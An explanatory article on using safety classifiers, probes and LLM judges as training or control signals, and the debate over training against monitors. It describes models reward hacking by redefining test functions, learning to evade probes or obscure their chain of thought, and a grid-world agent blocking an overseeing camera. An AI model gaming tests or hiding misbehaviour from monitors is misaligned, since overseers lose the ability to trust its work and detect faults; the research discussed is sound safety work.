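# Using Safety Classifiers as Training or Control Signals in AI Systems

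## What safety classifiers are and how a system can be trained on them

A safety classifier is a detector that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of something unsafe, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a lie to a user. Companies that deploy language models run these classifiers to stop harmful exchanges and to learn how their models behave. They can also feed the score back into the system, either to train it or to control its behaviour while it runs. This feedback may remove the unsafe behaviour, or it may only change how the behaviour appears, so that the classifier stops flagging it. In the second case, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that the system is safe.

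In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for example, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 3.0 points if it passed the unit tests (short programs that compare the code's results with the expected ones) and 0.5 points if it compiled. But an answer could also redefine the function that runs the tests so that they passed whatever the code did. Nobody prompted the model to look for this flaw or fine-tuned it to exploit one, yet without a classifier, every training run on these problems ended in reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. A safety classifier for this case has to distinguish a real solution from one that has disabled the tests.

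### What a classifier reads

Some classifiers read only text. The simplest is a filter, which passes or blocks a prompt or an answer. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities written around a conference of AI scientists, gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. A judge, which is a language model prompted to score another model's output, is more flexible because a developer can redirect it by rewriting its instructions. For the coding problems, Wong and colleagues used Qwen3 235B, a model about sixty times the size of the one it was scoring. Their prompt described the task and explained reward hacking in general terms, without mentioning the actual loophole, and the judge returned a score from 0 to 10. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*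 that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a judge can read that too. The reasoning may reveal what the answer hides. For example, a coding model might write that the problem is too hard and that replacing the test function would be quicker. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describe the chain of thought as a rare design choice that helps both performance and oversight. But training can alter the chain of thought like any other model output. Wong and colleagues trained their model without a chain of thought, so their classifiers could use only the answer and the model's internals.

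A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each of its layers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyber-offensive requests and found that the best of them did about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a language model handled the 8% of cases on which the probe was least confident, the error fell further, though with wide error bars. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into the public Gemini. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the new designs that fixed this did little against attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

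### Fitting a probe

To build a probe for the coding case, a researcher collects solutions, labels each one as honest or cheating, runs them through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher can choose which tokens to use. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a 2026 study of probes for lying, uses the last token of the response, by which point the model has settled on an honest or a deceptive answer. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages its score over all the tokens.

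The simplest probe is logistic regression, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write for deception as

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the output can be read as the probability that the case is a bad one (y = 1). Fitting the probe means finding the w and b whose probabilities best match the labels, under a loss that penalizes confident mistakes most. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) adds a penalty for large weights, a common guard against fitting chance patterns in the data. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the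 probe measures how far a case lies along it.

The procedure finds whatever direction separates the two sets of examples. If the cheating solutions in the training set happen to be longer, that direction may track length instead of cheating, and the fit will not reveal this. Probes can also be more complex than a single direction. Wong and colleagues added a small neural network and a learned weighting of tokens before the final score. They fitted most of their probes on related data from outside the coding task, as a developer who had not yet seen the hack would have to.

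### Thresholds and error rates

To turn a classifier's score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold above which a case counts as flagged. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 solutions, 100 of which involve cheating. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Cheats flagged (of 100) | Honest solutions flagged (of 900) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 40% | 1% |
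| 0.6 | 75 | 45 | 75% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 180 | 90% | 20% |

The true positive rate (or recall) is the share of bad cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common cheating is. At the 0.6 threshold, 75 of the 120 flags are correct. With 100 cheats among 10,000 solutions, the same two rates would give 75 correct flags and 495 false ones.

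The right threshold depends on what happens when the classifier flags something. Kramár and colleagues, who had a product to protect, gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Wong and colleagues set their standard threshold at a 5% false positive rate.

Researchers often report a single number that does not depend on the threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly picked bad case scores higher than a randomly picked good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It can flatter a classifier. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps and fitted a probe to detect false claims in the agents' reports. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for 1% false positives it caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs; at 2% it caught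 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. Even the last figure needs care, because the false positives are counted per turn and the catches per run. A run averaged 16 turns, and if errors fell independently a 5% rate per turn would put at least one false alarm in more than half of the honest runs. (Errors in one run probably cluster, which would lower that share.)

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. The training loop gives the policy a prompt, samples some outputs, scores each with a reward and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It then repeats the process with the updated policy, for 400 steps in the coding experiments. The reward can come from a program, such as a set of unit tests, or from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the textbook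 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that a reward model's score is at best a proxy for what people want and that the policy can over-optimise it.

One common restraint is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-reward answers.

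Wong and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update pushes towards or away from that answer. In the coding case, a group has 16 answers. If 15 of them compile but fail the tests, earning 0.5 points each, and one disables the tests and earns 3.5, the average is about 0.69. The cheat's reward is almost four standard deviations above that, so the update pushes very strongly towards it even if the policy found it only once, by chance. If a classifier flags the cheat and subtracts 3.0 points, all 16 answers score 0.5 and the rewards don't push the policy towards any of them. If the classifier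 misses the cheat, the update pushes towards it at full strength and favours the particular version that the classifier missed.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a policy on a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a term that serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. The policy generates no answers during training, so a safety classifier that helps to mark the pairs does so only once, before training begins. Under GRPO, by contrast, the classifier scores new answers at every step, from a policy that its earlier scores have already shaped.

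### Ways to connect a classifier

The possible connections differ in how much they let the system learn about the classifier. In rough order, from least to most:

1. Logging only. Developers record the scores and nothing happens automatically. A little information can still leak through the developers themselves, if they pick among saved versions of a model by how rarely the classifier fired. Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be minor.
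2. Blocking outputs. The system withholds a flagged output, or passes the case to an auditor or to a more trusted model. The policy's weights do not change, though an agent that meets a refusal in the middle of a task may try again in another way.
3. Choosing among samples. The policy produces several candidates and the system uses the one with the lowest score. The weights stay fixed here too, but the choice favours any unsafe answer that the classifier happens to underrate.
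4. Screening or labelling training data. Screening drops flagged answers before the update, so that the policy neither gains nor loses by them; the cheats that the classifier missed stay in, with their full reward. In labelling, the classifier helps to decide which answer of a pair counts as preferred, and the policy then trains on the pair.
5. Penalty or reward. The training loop subtracts points for a flagged answer. A thresholded penalty is all or nothing. A progressive penalty grows with the score, so of two flagged cheats the one with the slightly lower score comes out ahead, and the policy can improve its disguise by degrees.
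6. Gradients through the classifier. A probe is a smooth function of the activations, and calculus therefore gives, for each weight that feeds those activations, the direction of change that would lower the score. Training can follow those directions if developers add the score to the loss. A penalty supplies one number per finished answer, and a gradient supplies one for every such weight in the model.

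Wong and colleagues rank screening, the thresholded penalty and the progressive penalty in the same order, by how much signal each gives. The order is only a guide, since a heavy thresholded penalty can have a stronger effect than a light progressive one. Using gradients is mainly an option for probes, because a judge takes sampled text as input and, as Rafailov and colleagues note, sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable.

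### Reward models and monitors

Training on safety scores is common, and few people object to it in principle. Lambert counts safety among the early popular uses of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers applied to make models harmless as well as helpful. A reward model fitted to people's judgements of which answer does less harm is effectively a safety classifier. Other developers write rules and prompt a language model to score answers against them, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

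Shah and colleagues use the word "judge" for any cheaper AI system that oversees another, whether as a reward model in training or as a monitor at deployment. Nobody needs to believe a reward model's scores after training, because developers can test the finished model by other means. But people rely on a monitor's readings as evidence about the system, and the monitor has to catch the failures that remain after training, many of them rare and unlike anything in the training data.

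Researchers disagree about using the same classifier both to train a model and to check it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the coding model is trained under a penalty from a probe, and by the end the probe flags almost nothing. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may now cheat in a way the probe misses, and the scores would look the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues generally recommend checking a model with different techniques from the ones used to train it. This means keeping some good classifiers out of training, and researchers disagree about when the more reliable check justifies giving up those training signals.

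## Deciding whether to train on a safety classifier at all

The best-known argument against training on a safety classifier comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He added, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He did not estimate the proportions. Elsewhere in the list, he explained why even a small share of hidden thoughts would worry him. He expected that training a weak system not to plot against its makers would produce only local patches, which would break in a far more capable system. He also argued that learning that a medium-strength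 system is planning to kill people does not teach anyone how to build a stronger system without such plans.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), which is quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the debate. An AI produces an output X by a method M, and people analyse M with a technique T. Under the rule, developers may train only on X. His reason is that developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and a model trained on T learns to obscure its thinking and defeat T. For the coding model of the previous section, the rule would allow a penalty from a judge that reads only the finished program but forbid the same penalty from a probe. Following the rule may not protect T, however. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs alone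 can still make a model's written reasoning less revealing. According to the survey, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on judgements of outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and the problems that remain are harder to find.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) asked which interpretability tools would keep working if developers trained on their results, and called such tools robust to training. In his example, a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about the coins, but otherwise it may care as much as before without the tool detecting it. In 2022 Hubinger described progress towards robust tools as "essentially nonexistent". He thought the best route was to understand how training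 changes the weights while it is happening, so that researchers could tell whether training had really improved the model or had exploited a flaw in the tool.

Hubinger still wanted researchers to train on the tools they had and study how the tools failed. Learning to do this reliably was also a large part of his goal. He would start to think that solving alignment was within reach once developers could train a model not to think in some particular way and trust their tools to confirm it for every part of the model. Even this assumed that the model was not deliberately deceiving them.

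### The case for research and the case for use

Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) responds to talk of a forbidden technique. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues. He does not know whether developers should use model internals to train frontier models, but he thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. He argues that some of what people want from a model is easier to specify using its internals, such as whether it did something for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being watched. He also points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. He sees no principled reason for the convention of training on a model's behaviour, avoiding training on its chain of thought and ignoring its internals.

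One commenter said that a reward model with a linear final layer is basically a probe already, and that using it in training did not greatly harm interpretability. The comparison is loose, because a reward model is usually a separate network that reads its own activations, which training the policy does not change.

Much of Nanda's post lists things he doesn't know, including whether developers who train against a probe can fit a new one afterwards that works, whether the damage would spread to other kinds of tool, and how much harder a probe is to defeat when training sends no gradients through it. Nanda is less worried when the probe's score serves only as a reward, without gradients through the probe. One commenter guessed that this is more dangerous, because evasion learned from rewards would carry over to other probes, whereas gradients through one probe would mostly just break that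 probe.

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He proposes building training around tools that read a model's internals, which he calls "intentional design". Each training example, he argues, teaches a model several things at once. A model trained on texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label, to show which features an example would strengthen. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk. According to McGrath, deleting the pirate features from the update does not work, because the model still learns to talk like a pirate in another way. He reports that other methods do work and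 groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop", backprop being the procedure that computes the gradients. So far, these methods handle relatively simple behaviours.

Goodfire gains commercially if customers believe that training on internals is safe. It announced a Series B funding round in February 2026, and in August it opened a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models. McGrath thanks Nanda for comments on a draft of the essay, so their views are not entirely independent.

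### Removing the behaviour or hiding it

Yudkowsky allows that training on a detector does some good, and McGrath admits that simple versions of the method teach a model to fool the probe. They disagree about how much of each to expect. Nanda expects the balance to depend on what else the model could do to earn its reward, because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, tends to find the easiest option. If a coding model can solve most of its problems honestly, a penalty on cheating only has to make cheating less attractive than honest work. But if the problems are too hard for it and only cheats pass the tests, the penalty has to hold up against every way around it that training can find. McGrath offers some hopeful evidence from a Goodfire experiment on hallucinations, in which a probe supplied the reward by reading a frozen copy of the model and could still detect hallucinations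 in the trained model.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, used Bayes' rule to show how much it matters whether developers train against a misalignment test or save it for validation. Suppose that 10% of the AIs a developer might train are aligned, and that 90% of the aligned ones pass the test, as do 10% of the misaligned ones. Suppose also that the test is easy to get round, because a tiny change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. If developers penalise failure during training, MacDermott expects an aligned model about 10% of the time, the same as with no test. If they instead test only at the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another training idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is because aligned models are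 nine times as likely to pass, which raises the odds of alignment from 1 to 9 to even.

MacDermott concludes that using a detector for training is doomed and that using one for validation is a good idea. His numbers support this only if the penalty makes no model better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, objects that training on a test can also raise the share of models that are aligned, and that the gain may outweigh the loss of accuracy in the test. For honest and cheating models, the equation in the reply becomes

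odds(honest | clean) = odds(honest) × P(clean | honest) / P(clean | cheating)

Here "clean" means that the monitor did not flag the model. Training on the monitor changes both parts of the right-hand side. It should raise the prior odds that a model is honest, but it may lower the ratio, which measures how strongly a clean reading indicates honesty.

An example with assumed numbers shows how the two effects combine. Before the developer trains on the monitor, 10% of models cheat, and the monitor flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest models. The odds that a model is honest start at 9 to 1. A clean reading multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so a model with a clean reading has a 1.2% chance of being a cheat. After training, half of the cheats have become honest, and the other half have learned to look honest, so the monitor flags only 5% of them. The starting odds improve to 19 to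 1, but a clean reading no longer changes them, because the monitor flags cheats and honest models at the same rate. The chance that a model with a clean reading is a cheat rises to 5.0%. The table gives these results as counts and shows the effect of a second check that the developer kept out of training.

| Assumed case, for 10,000 models | Cheats | Cheats that pass as clean | Honest models that pass as clean | Chance that a clean model cheats | Models flagged |
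|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, monitor only | 1,000 | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% | 13.5% |
| Trained, monitor only | 500 | 475 | 9,025 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trained, second check catches 80% | 500 | 95 | 8,574 | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| Trained, second check catches 40% | 500 | 285 | 8,574 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

Training has halved the number of cheats, but almost five times as many cheats as before now pass as clean. The developer cannot see this in the monitor's readings, because the share of models flagged falls from 13.5% to 5.0%, just as it would have if every cheat had become honest.

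The result depends mainly on the assumptions about how many cheating models training makes honest and how visible the rest remain. If the rest are as well hidden as in the example, training has to make about 88% of all cheating models honest before a clean reading is as informative as it was before training. If training makes only half of them honest, the monitor must still flag about 79% of the rest. The false alarm rate hardly matters. If training also lowered it from 5% to 1%, the chance that a model with a clean reading cheats would be 4.8% instead of 5.0%.

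### Whether another check survives

Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, rejected the idea that critics apply a double standard to model internals. He argued that what matters is having a held-out detector, one that training has not touched. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. But if a developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour is no longer visible, the obvious possibility is that the internals now hide it, and the developer has nothing left to check.

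Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, which don't necessarily fail together. If a linear probe breaks, a non-linear one might still work. So might a probe for another concept, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He is more concerned about developers who refit their probe during training, say every 100 steps. This probably makes the training more effective, but it also puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably fit a new one after training. Nanda also doubts that developers have much of a check to lose, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts and, as of February 2026, he regarded the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental.

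Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing, much as machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set and a test set. The training tools must take little compute because they run at every step; sparse autoencoders would be one example. A developer has to test a finished model only once before release, so the testing tools can be slower and more thorough, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. McGrath acknowledges that all the proposed solutions are hypothetical for now, and that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. If a model came to violate this assumption, several of the tools could fail at once.

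In the numerical example, suppose the second check flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest models, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. A model that passes both then has a 1.1% chance of being a cheat. Both this chance and the share of models flagged are about the same as with the monitor alone before training. But this comparison makes training look better than it is, because a developer who has the second check could also use it without training on the monitor. Applied to models not trained on the monitor, the two checks together would lower the chance to 0.2% and flag 18.6% of models.

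If the second check catches only 40% of cheats, the chance after training is 3.2%. The relevant catch rate is for cheats that remain after training, when the model has learned to get past the monitor. A check that relies on the same signs as the monitor might catch 80% of ordinary cheats but only 40% of these. A developer who measured it on ordinary cheats would then estimate the risk at 1.1% when it was actually 3.2%.

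*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review from the research group Aether, does not rule out training on any signal in advance, whether it comes from outputs, written reasoning or internals, as long as developers keep some uncorrelated measures for validation. Two measures can be correlated because they miss the same misbehaviour or because training on one makes both worse. The Aether researchers are still studying how closely different monitors are correlated, and until more is known they advise against training on anything that resembles the measures used for evaluation. This position is closer to Schoen's than the review's title suggests. It differs from Mowshowitz's rule because it depends more on what validation would remain after training than on which part of the model the classifier reads.

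### What would take the classifier's place

A developer who refuses to train on the monitor still has to deal with the models it flags. In the example, it flags 1,350 of the 10,000 models not trained on it, including 900 cheats and 450 honest ones. The 1.2% risk applies only to the models that pass.

MacDermott's answer is to discard flagged models and train new ones. With his numbers, a model passes the test 18% of the time, so a developer would need between five and six attempts on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* considers a case where each training run costs $10 billion and an organisation will discard only a few models before it gives up on this approach. A developer with money for just one run may end up deploying the model whatever the test shows. In that case, training on the monitor is better, because in the example it lowers the share of cheats before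 anyone checks the monitor's reading from 10% to 5%.

Starting again also helps only if the next attempt has a fair chance of a different result. A commenter on MacDermott's post expected the attempts to be correlated, because either alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some ideas work and others fail. He also accepted that the numbers could be much worse. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The reply to his post proposes using the failures to learn which training ideas are bad, instead of drawing new ones at random. This lets some information from the test reach training through the people who choose what to try next. MacDermott thinks this kind of indirect overfitting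 happens but is a much smaller problem than training directly on the test.

When a fault has a known cause, developers have easier remedies than training on a safety classifier. In the coding case, they could repair the scoring program so that an answer can no longer redefine the function that runs the tests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that developers have a judge describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turn the description into a principle, and train the model to follow it. The author's intuition is that this would produce less hiding than a penalty does. The author also considers it reasonable to train away less dangerous faults, such as sloppy work and reward hacking, but thinks a model caught scheming against its developers should probably not be deployed at all.

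The reply to MacDermott adds that early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a test that it could easily fake later. A developer could use the test at that stage to steer the model towards honesty, and accept that the test will be worthless as a check by the end of training. This works only if the honesty lasts as the model becomes more capable. The reply assumes that it can, but offers no evidence.

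### Research and frontier training

Nanda distinguishes research on these methods from their use in frontier models, and confidently defends only the research. He thinks the findings are unlikely to be used in frontier training soon, because the software that trains those models is complex and highly tuned, and adding probes to it would be "a massive pain". Commenters disputed this, and one estimated that the change would take a few days at most. Nanda partly conceded the point for the case where the probe score is just another part of the reward, which he then called only "fairly annoying". Engineering difficulty is therefore a weak safeguard, especially against this method, which is the simplest way to train on a probe.

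Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes hiding, but he thinks they should first have to show that it doesn't. He cited Anthropic, which at first trained on the chain of thought, and OpenAI, which published evidence of the danger but, he said, still used a method that affects written reasoning without showing that it was safe. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily test whether a commercial method causes hiding, and that he would probably assign someone to do it. But he added that critics would also have to show that the method fails to remove the behaviour or that it breaks an important tool. The importance of the chain of thought was easier to show, since anyone can read it and see its use.

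Companies may also train on a check without meaning to. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic mistakenly exposed its models' written reasoning to training pressure more than once. Redwood warns that developers can put such pressure on many properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then mislead them badly. Goodfire's division of tools and Aether's red line both depend on developers knowing exactly which signals have influenced training, and Anthropic failed to keep track of this despite having every reason to.

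*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a rule for training frontier models on interpretability tools. A company that does this would have to run its safety evaluations on the version from before that training, publish that version, and make it as available as the new one. The tools' readings of the older model would still be informative, and people would trust the new model no more than the old one. However, the later training could still introduce faults that the old version never had.

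McGrath writes that the proposed solutions need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that Goodfire would hold back, and could not see where investors expected the company's profits to come from if not from frontier developers. Nanda thought those developers would be poor customers because there are only about five of them and each could do the work itself. He guessed that firms that fine-tune open models would be a better market because they are more numerous and less expert. If he is right, the first companies to train on internals commercially may also be the least able to keep an independent check.

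## How optimisation finds a classifier's errors

Once a developer decides to train on a safety classifier, the training will favour some of the classifier's errors over others, and a short calculation shows which. It starts from the usual objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and adds a term for the classifier:

J(π) = E[r(x) − λ·s(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and E is an average over the outputs x that the policy produces. The task reward for an output is r(x), the classifier's score is s(x), and λ sets how many points each unit of that score subtracts. The last term, the KL penalty, is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the policy's outputs.

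Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens without the last term. The best policy then puts all its probability on whichever output has the highest reward, and this happens even if the rewards are perfect. The KL term gives a different optimum, which has an exact formula. Write u(x) for the net reward r(x) − λ·s(x), and define

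π\*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(u(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(x) = β·log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z. If we put this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are the same, so π\* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and traces it to earlier work that treats control as a form of Bayesian inference. In this interpretation, the starting model is the prior and exp(u(x)/β) serves as the evidence.

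The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its net reward, u. The ratio of output a's probability to output b's therefore changes by a factor of exp((u(a) − u(b))/β). When β is small, this factor can be very large, and an error that was very rare at the start can become most of the policy's output.

### Three behaviours

Suppose the coding model from the earlier sections starts out giving honest answers 90% of the time, cheats that the classifier detects 9.9% of the time, and cheats that it misses 0.1% of the time. An honest answer gets a reward of 1, and a cheat gets 2 because it passes more of the tests. The classifier gives detected cheats a score of 1 and everything else 0. With λ set to 3, the net rewards are 1 for an honest answer, −1 for a detected cheat and 2 for an undetected one. These numbers are invented, but the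 formula determines what follows from them.

| | Honest | Detected cheats | Undetected cheats | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 98.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| β = 0.2 | 85.8% | under 0.001% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| β = 0.147 | 50% | under 0.001% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.1 | 3.9% | under 0.001% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

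The penalty works as intended until β falls to about 0.57, by which point total cheating has dropped from 10% to just under 1%. At lower values of β, cheating rises again, while the share of answers that the classifier flags keeps falling. The classifier's catch rate also drops sharply well before cheating becomes common. It flags 99% of the starting model's cheats, but only about a fifth of those that remain at β = 0.5.

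Raising λ would not help, because an undetected cheat never incurs the penalty. A penalty ten times as large would make detected cheats rarer still but leave the ratio of undetected cheats to honest answers unchanged. That ratio depends on how common undetected cheats were at the start, how much more reward they receive than honest answers, and β. The two behaviours become equally common when β equals the difference in reward divided by the natural logarithm of the starting ratio of honest answers to undetected cheats. In the example, this is 1/ln(900), or 0.147.

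Rarity is a weak defence because the β at which undetected cheats overtake honest answers depends on the logarithm of how rare they are. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million answers, they would still overtake honest answers at β = 0.073. Halving the extra point they earn would have almost the same effect. A developer may therefore gain more by repairing the tests, or by giving the model problems it can solve honestly, than by greatly shrinking the classifier's blind spot. A larger β also keeps rare evasions rare, as researchers have measured with a lie detector, but it limits the other, intended learning from the reward.

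Korbak and colleagues also describe a target that involves no reward, in which unacceptable outputs have probability zero and all others keep their relative proportions. Discarding every flagged answer and sampling again achieves this. In the example, it would leave undetected cheats at 0.11% of answers, compared with 0.1% at the start. The classifier still misses the same cheats, but the model isn't rewarded for producing them.

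The example assumes that the classifier always catches a given cheat or always misses it. Wong and colleagues also trained against monitors that made random mistakes, which they simulated by flipping a share of the correct labels. No version of a cheat reliably escapes such a monitor, so the result depends on whether the monitor is accurate enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain on average. Real classifiers are usually closer to the example, since their mistakes follow patterns that a policy can learn.

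### Stopping short of the optimum, and going past the familiar

The formula describes the distribution over outputs that training would produce if it ran to completion and could reach any distribution. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of this target from the training used to approximate it, and either can go wrong. If a run falls short of the optimum, the resulting model may look safer than one that fully optimised the same objective.

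One reason training can miss a classifier's errors is that it learns only from the outputs it samples. If a run drew 400,000 answers from the starting model, about 400 would be undetected cheats of the kind in the example. A cheat that the starting model produces once in ten million answers would probably never appear, however high its reward would have been. Under GRPO, with 16 answers to a group, a cheat with a 0.1% chance per answer appears in about 1.6% of groups, and only those groups reinforce it. As the policy becomes more likely to produce the cheat, it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often.

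Training may also just stop early. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent has to put a ball in a box while a camera watches. The agent can score twice if it blocks the camera. In the published results that Heath started from, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. MONA, which shortens the agent's planning horizon and rewards it with an overseer's approval, reduced this to zero, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. That overseer had exact foresight, but Heath replaced it with two fitted models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward.

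In the best of these runs, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath thinks the agents were under-trained, which seems right. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to block the camera, so the absence of blocking is poor evidence that fitted approval is safe.

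Longer training can move a policy far from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n can only return something the starting model produced, and its divergence from that model grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. A policy can therefore reach outputs that the classifier misjudges through a series of intermediate behaviours, each fairly likely given the one before, even if the starting model would almost never have produced those outputs. Auditing a large sample of the starting model's outputs for cheats that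 the classifier missed would not reveal these errors.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The three-behaviour example takes the classifier's errors as given. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation produces a gap between a proxy and a goal. The paper is about metrics in general, including those used in public policy, but each mechanism has a counterpart for safety classifiers.

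Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a system generates 16 answers and returns the one with the lowest probe score. That answer is probably safer than average, but the probe's error probably also lowered its score, so the score overstates how safe it is. Gao and colleagues show that when true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true improvement is the apparent improvement multiplied by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). If true safety has three times the variance of the noise, an answer that looks 2 points safer than average is about 1.5 points safer on average.

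Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Both are right, since a developer cannot remove the gap but can estimate it. If this kind of noise were the only problem, safer-looking answers would always be safer on average, however hard the system selected for them.

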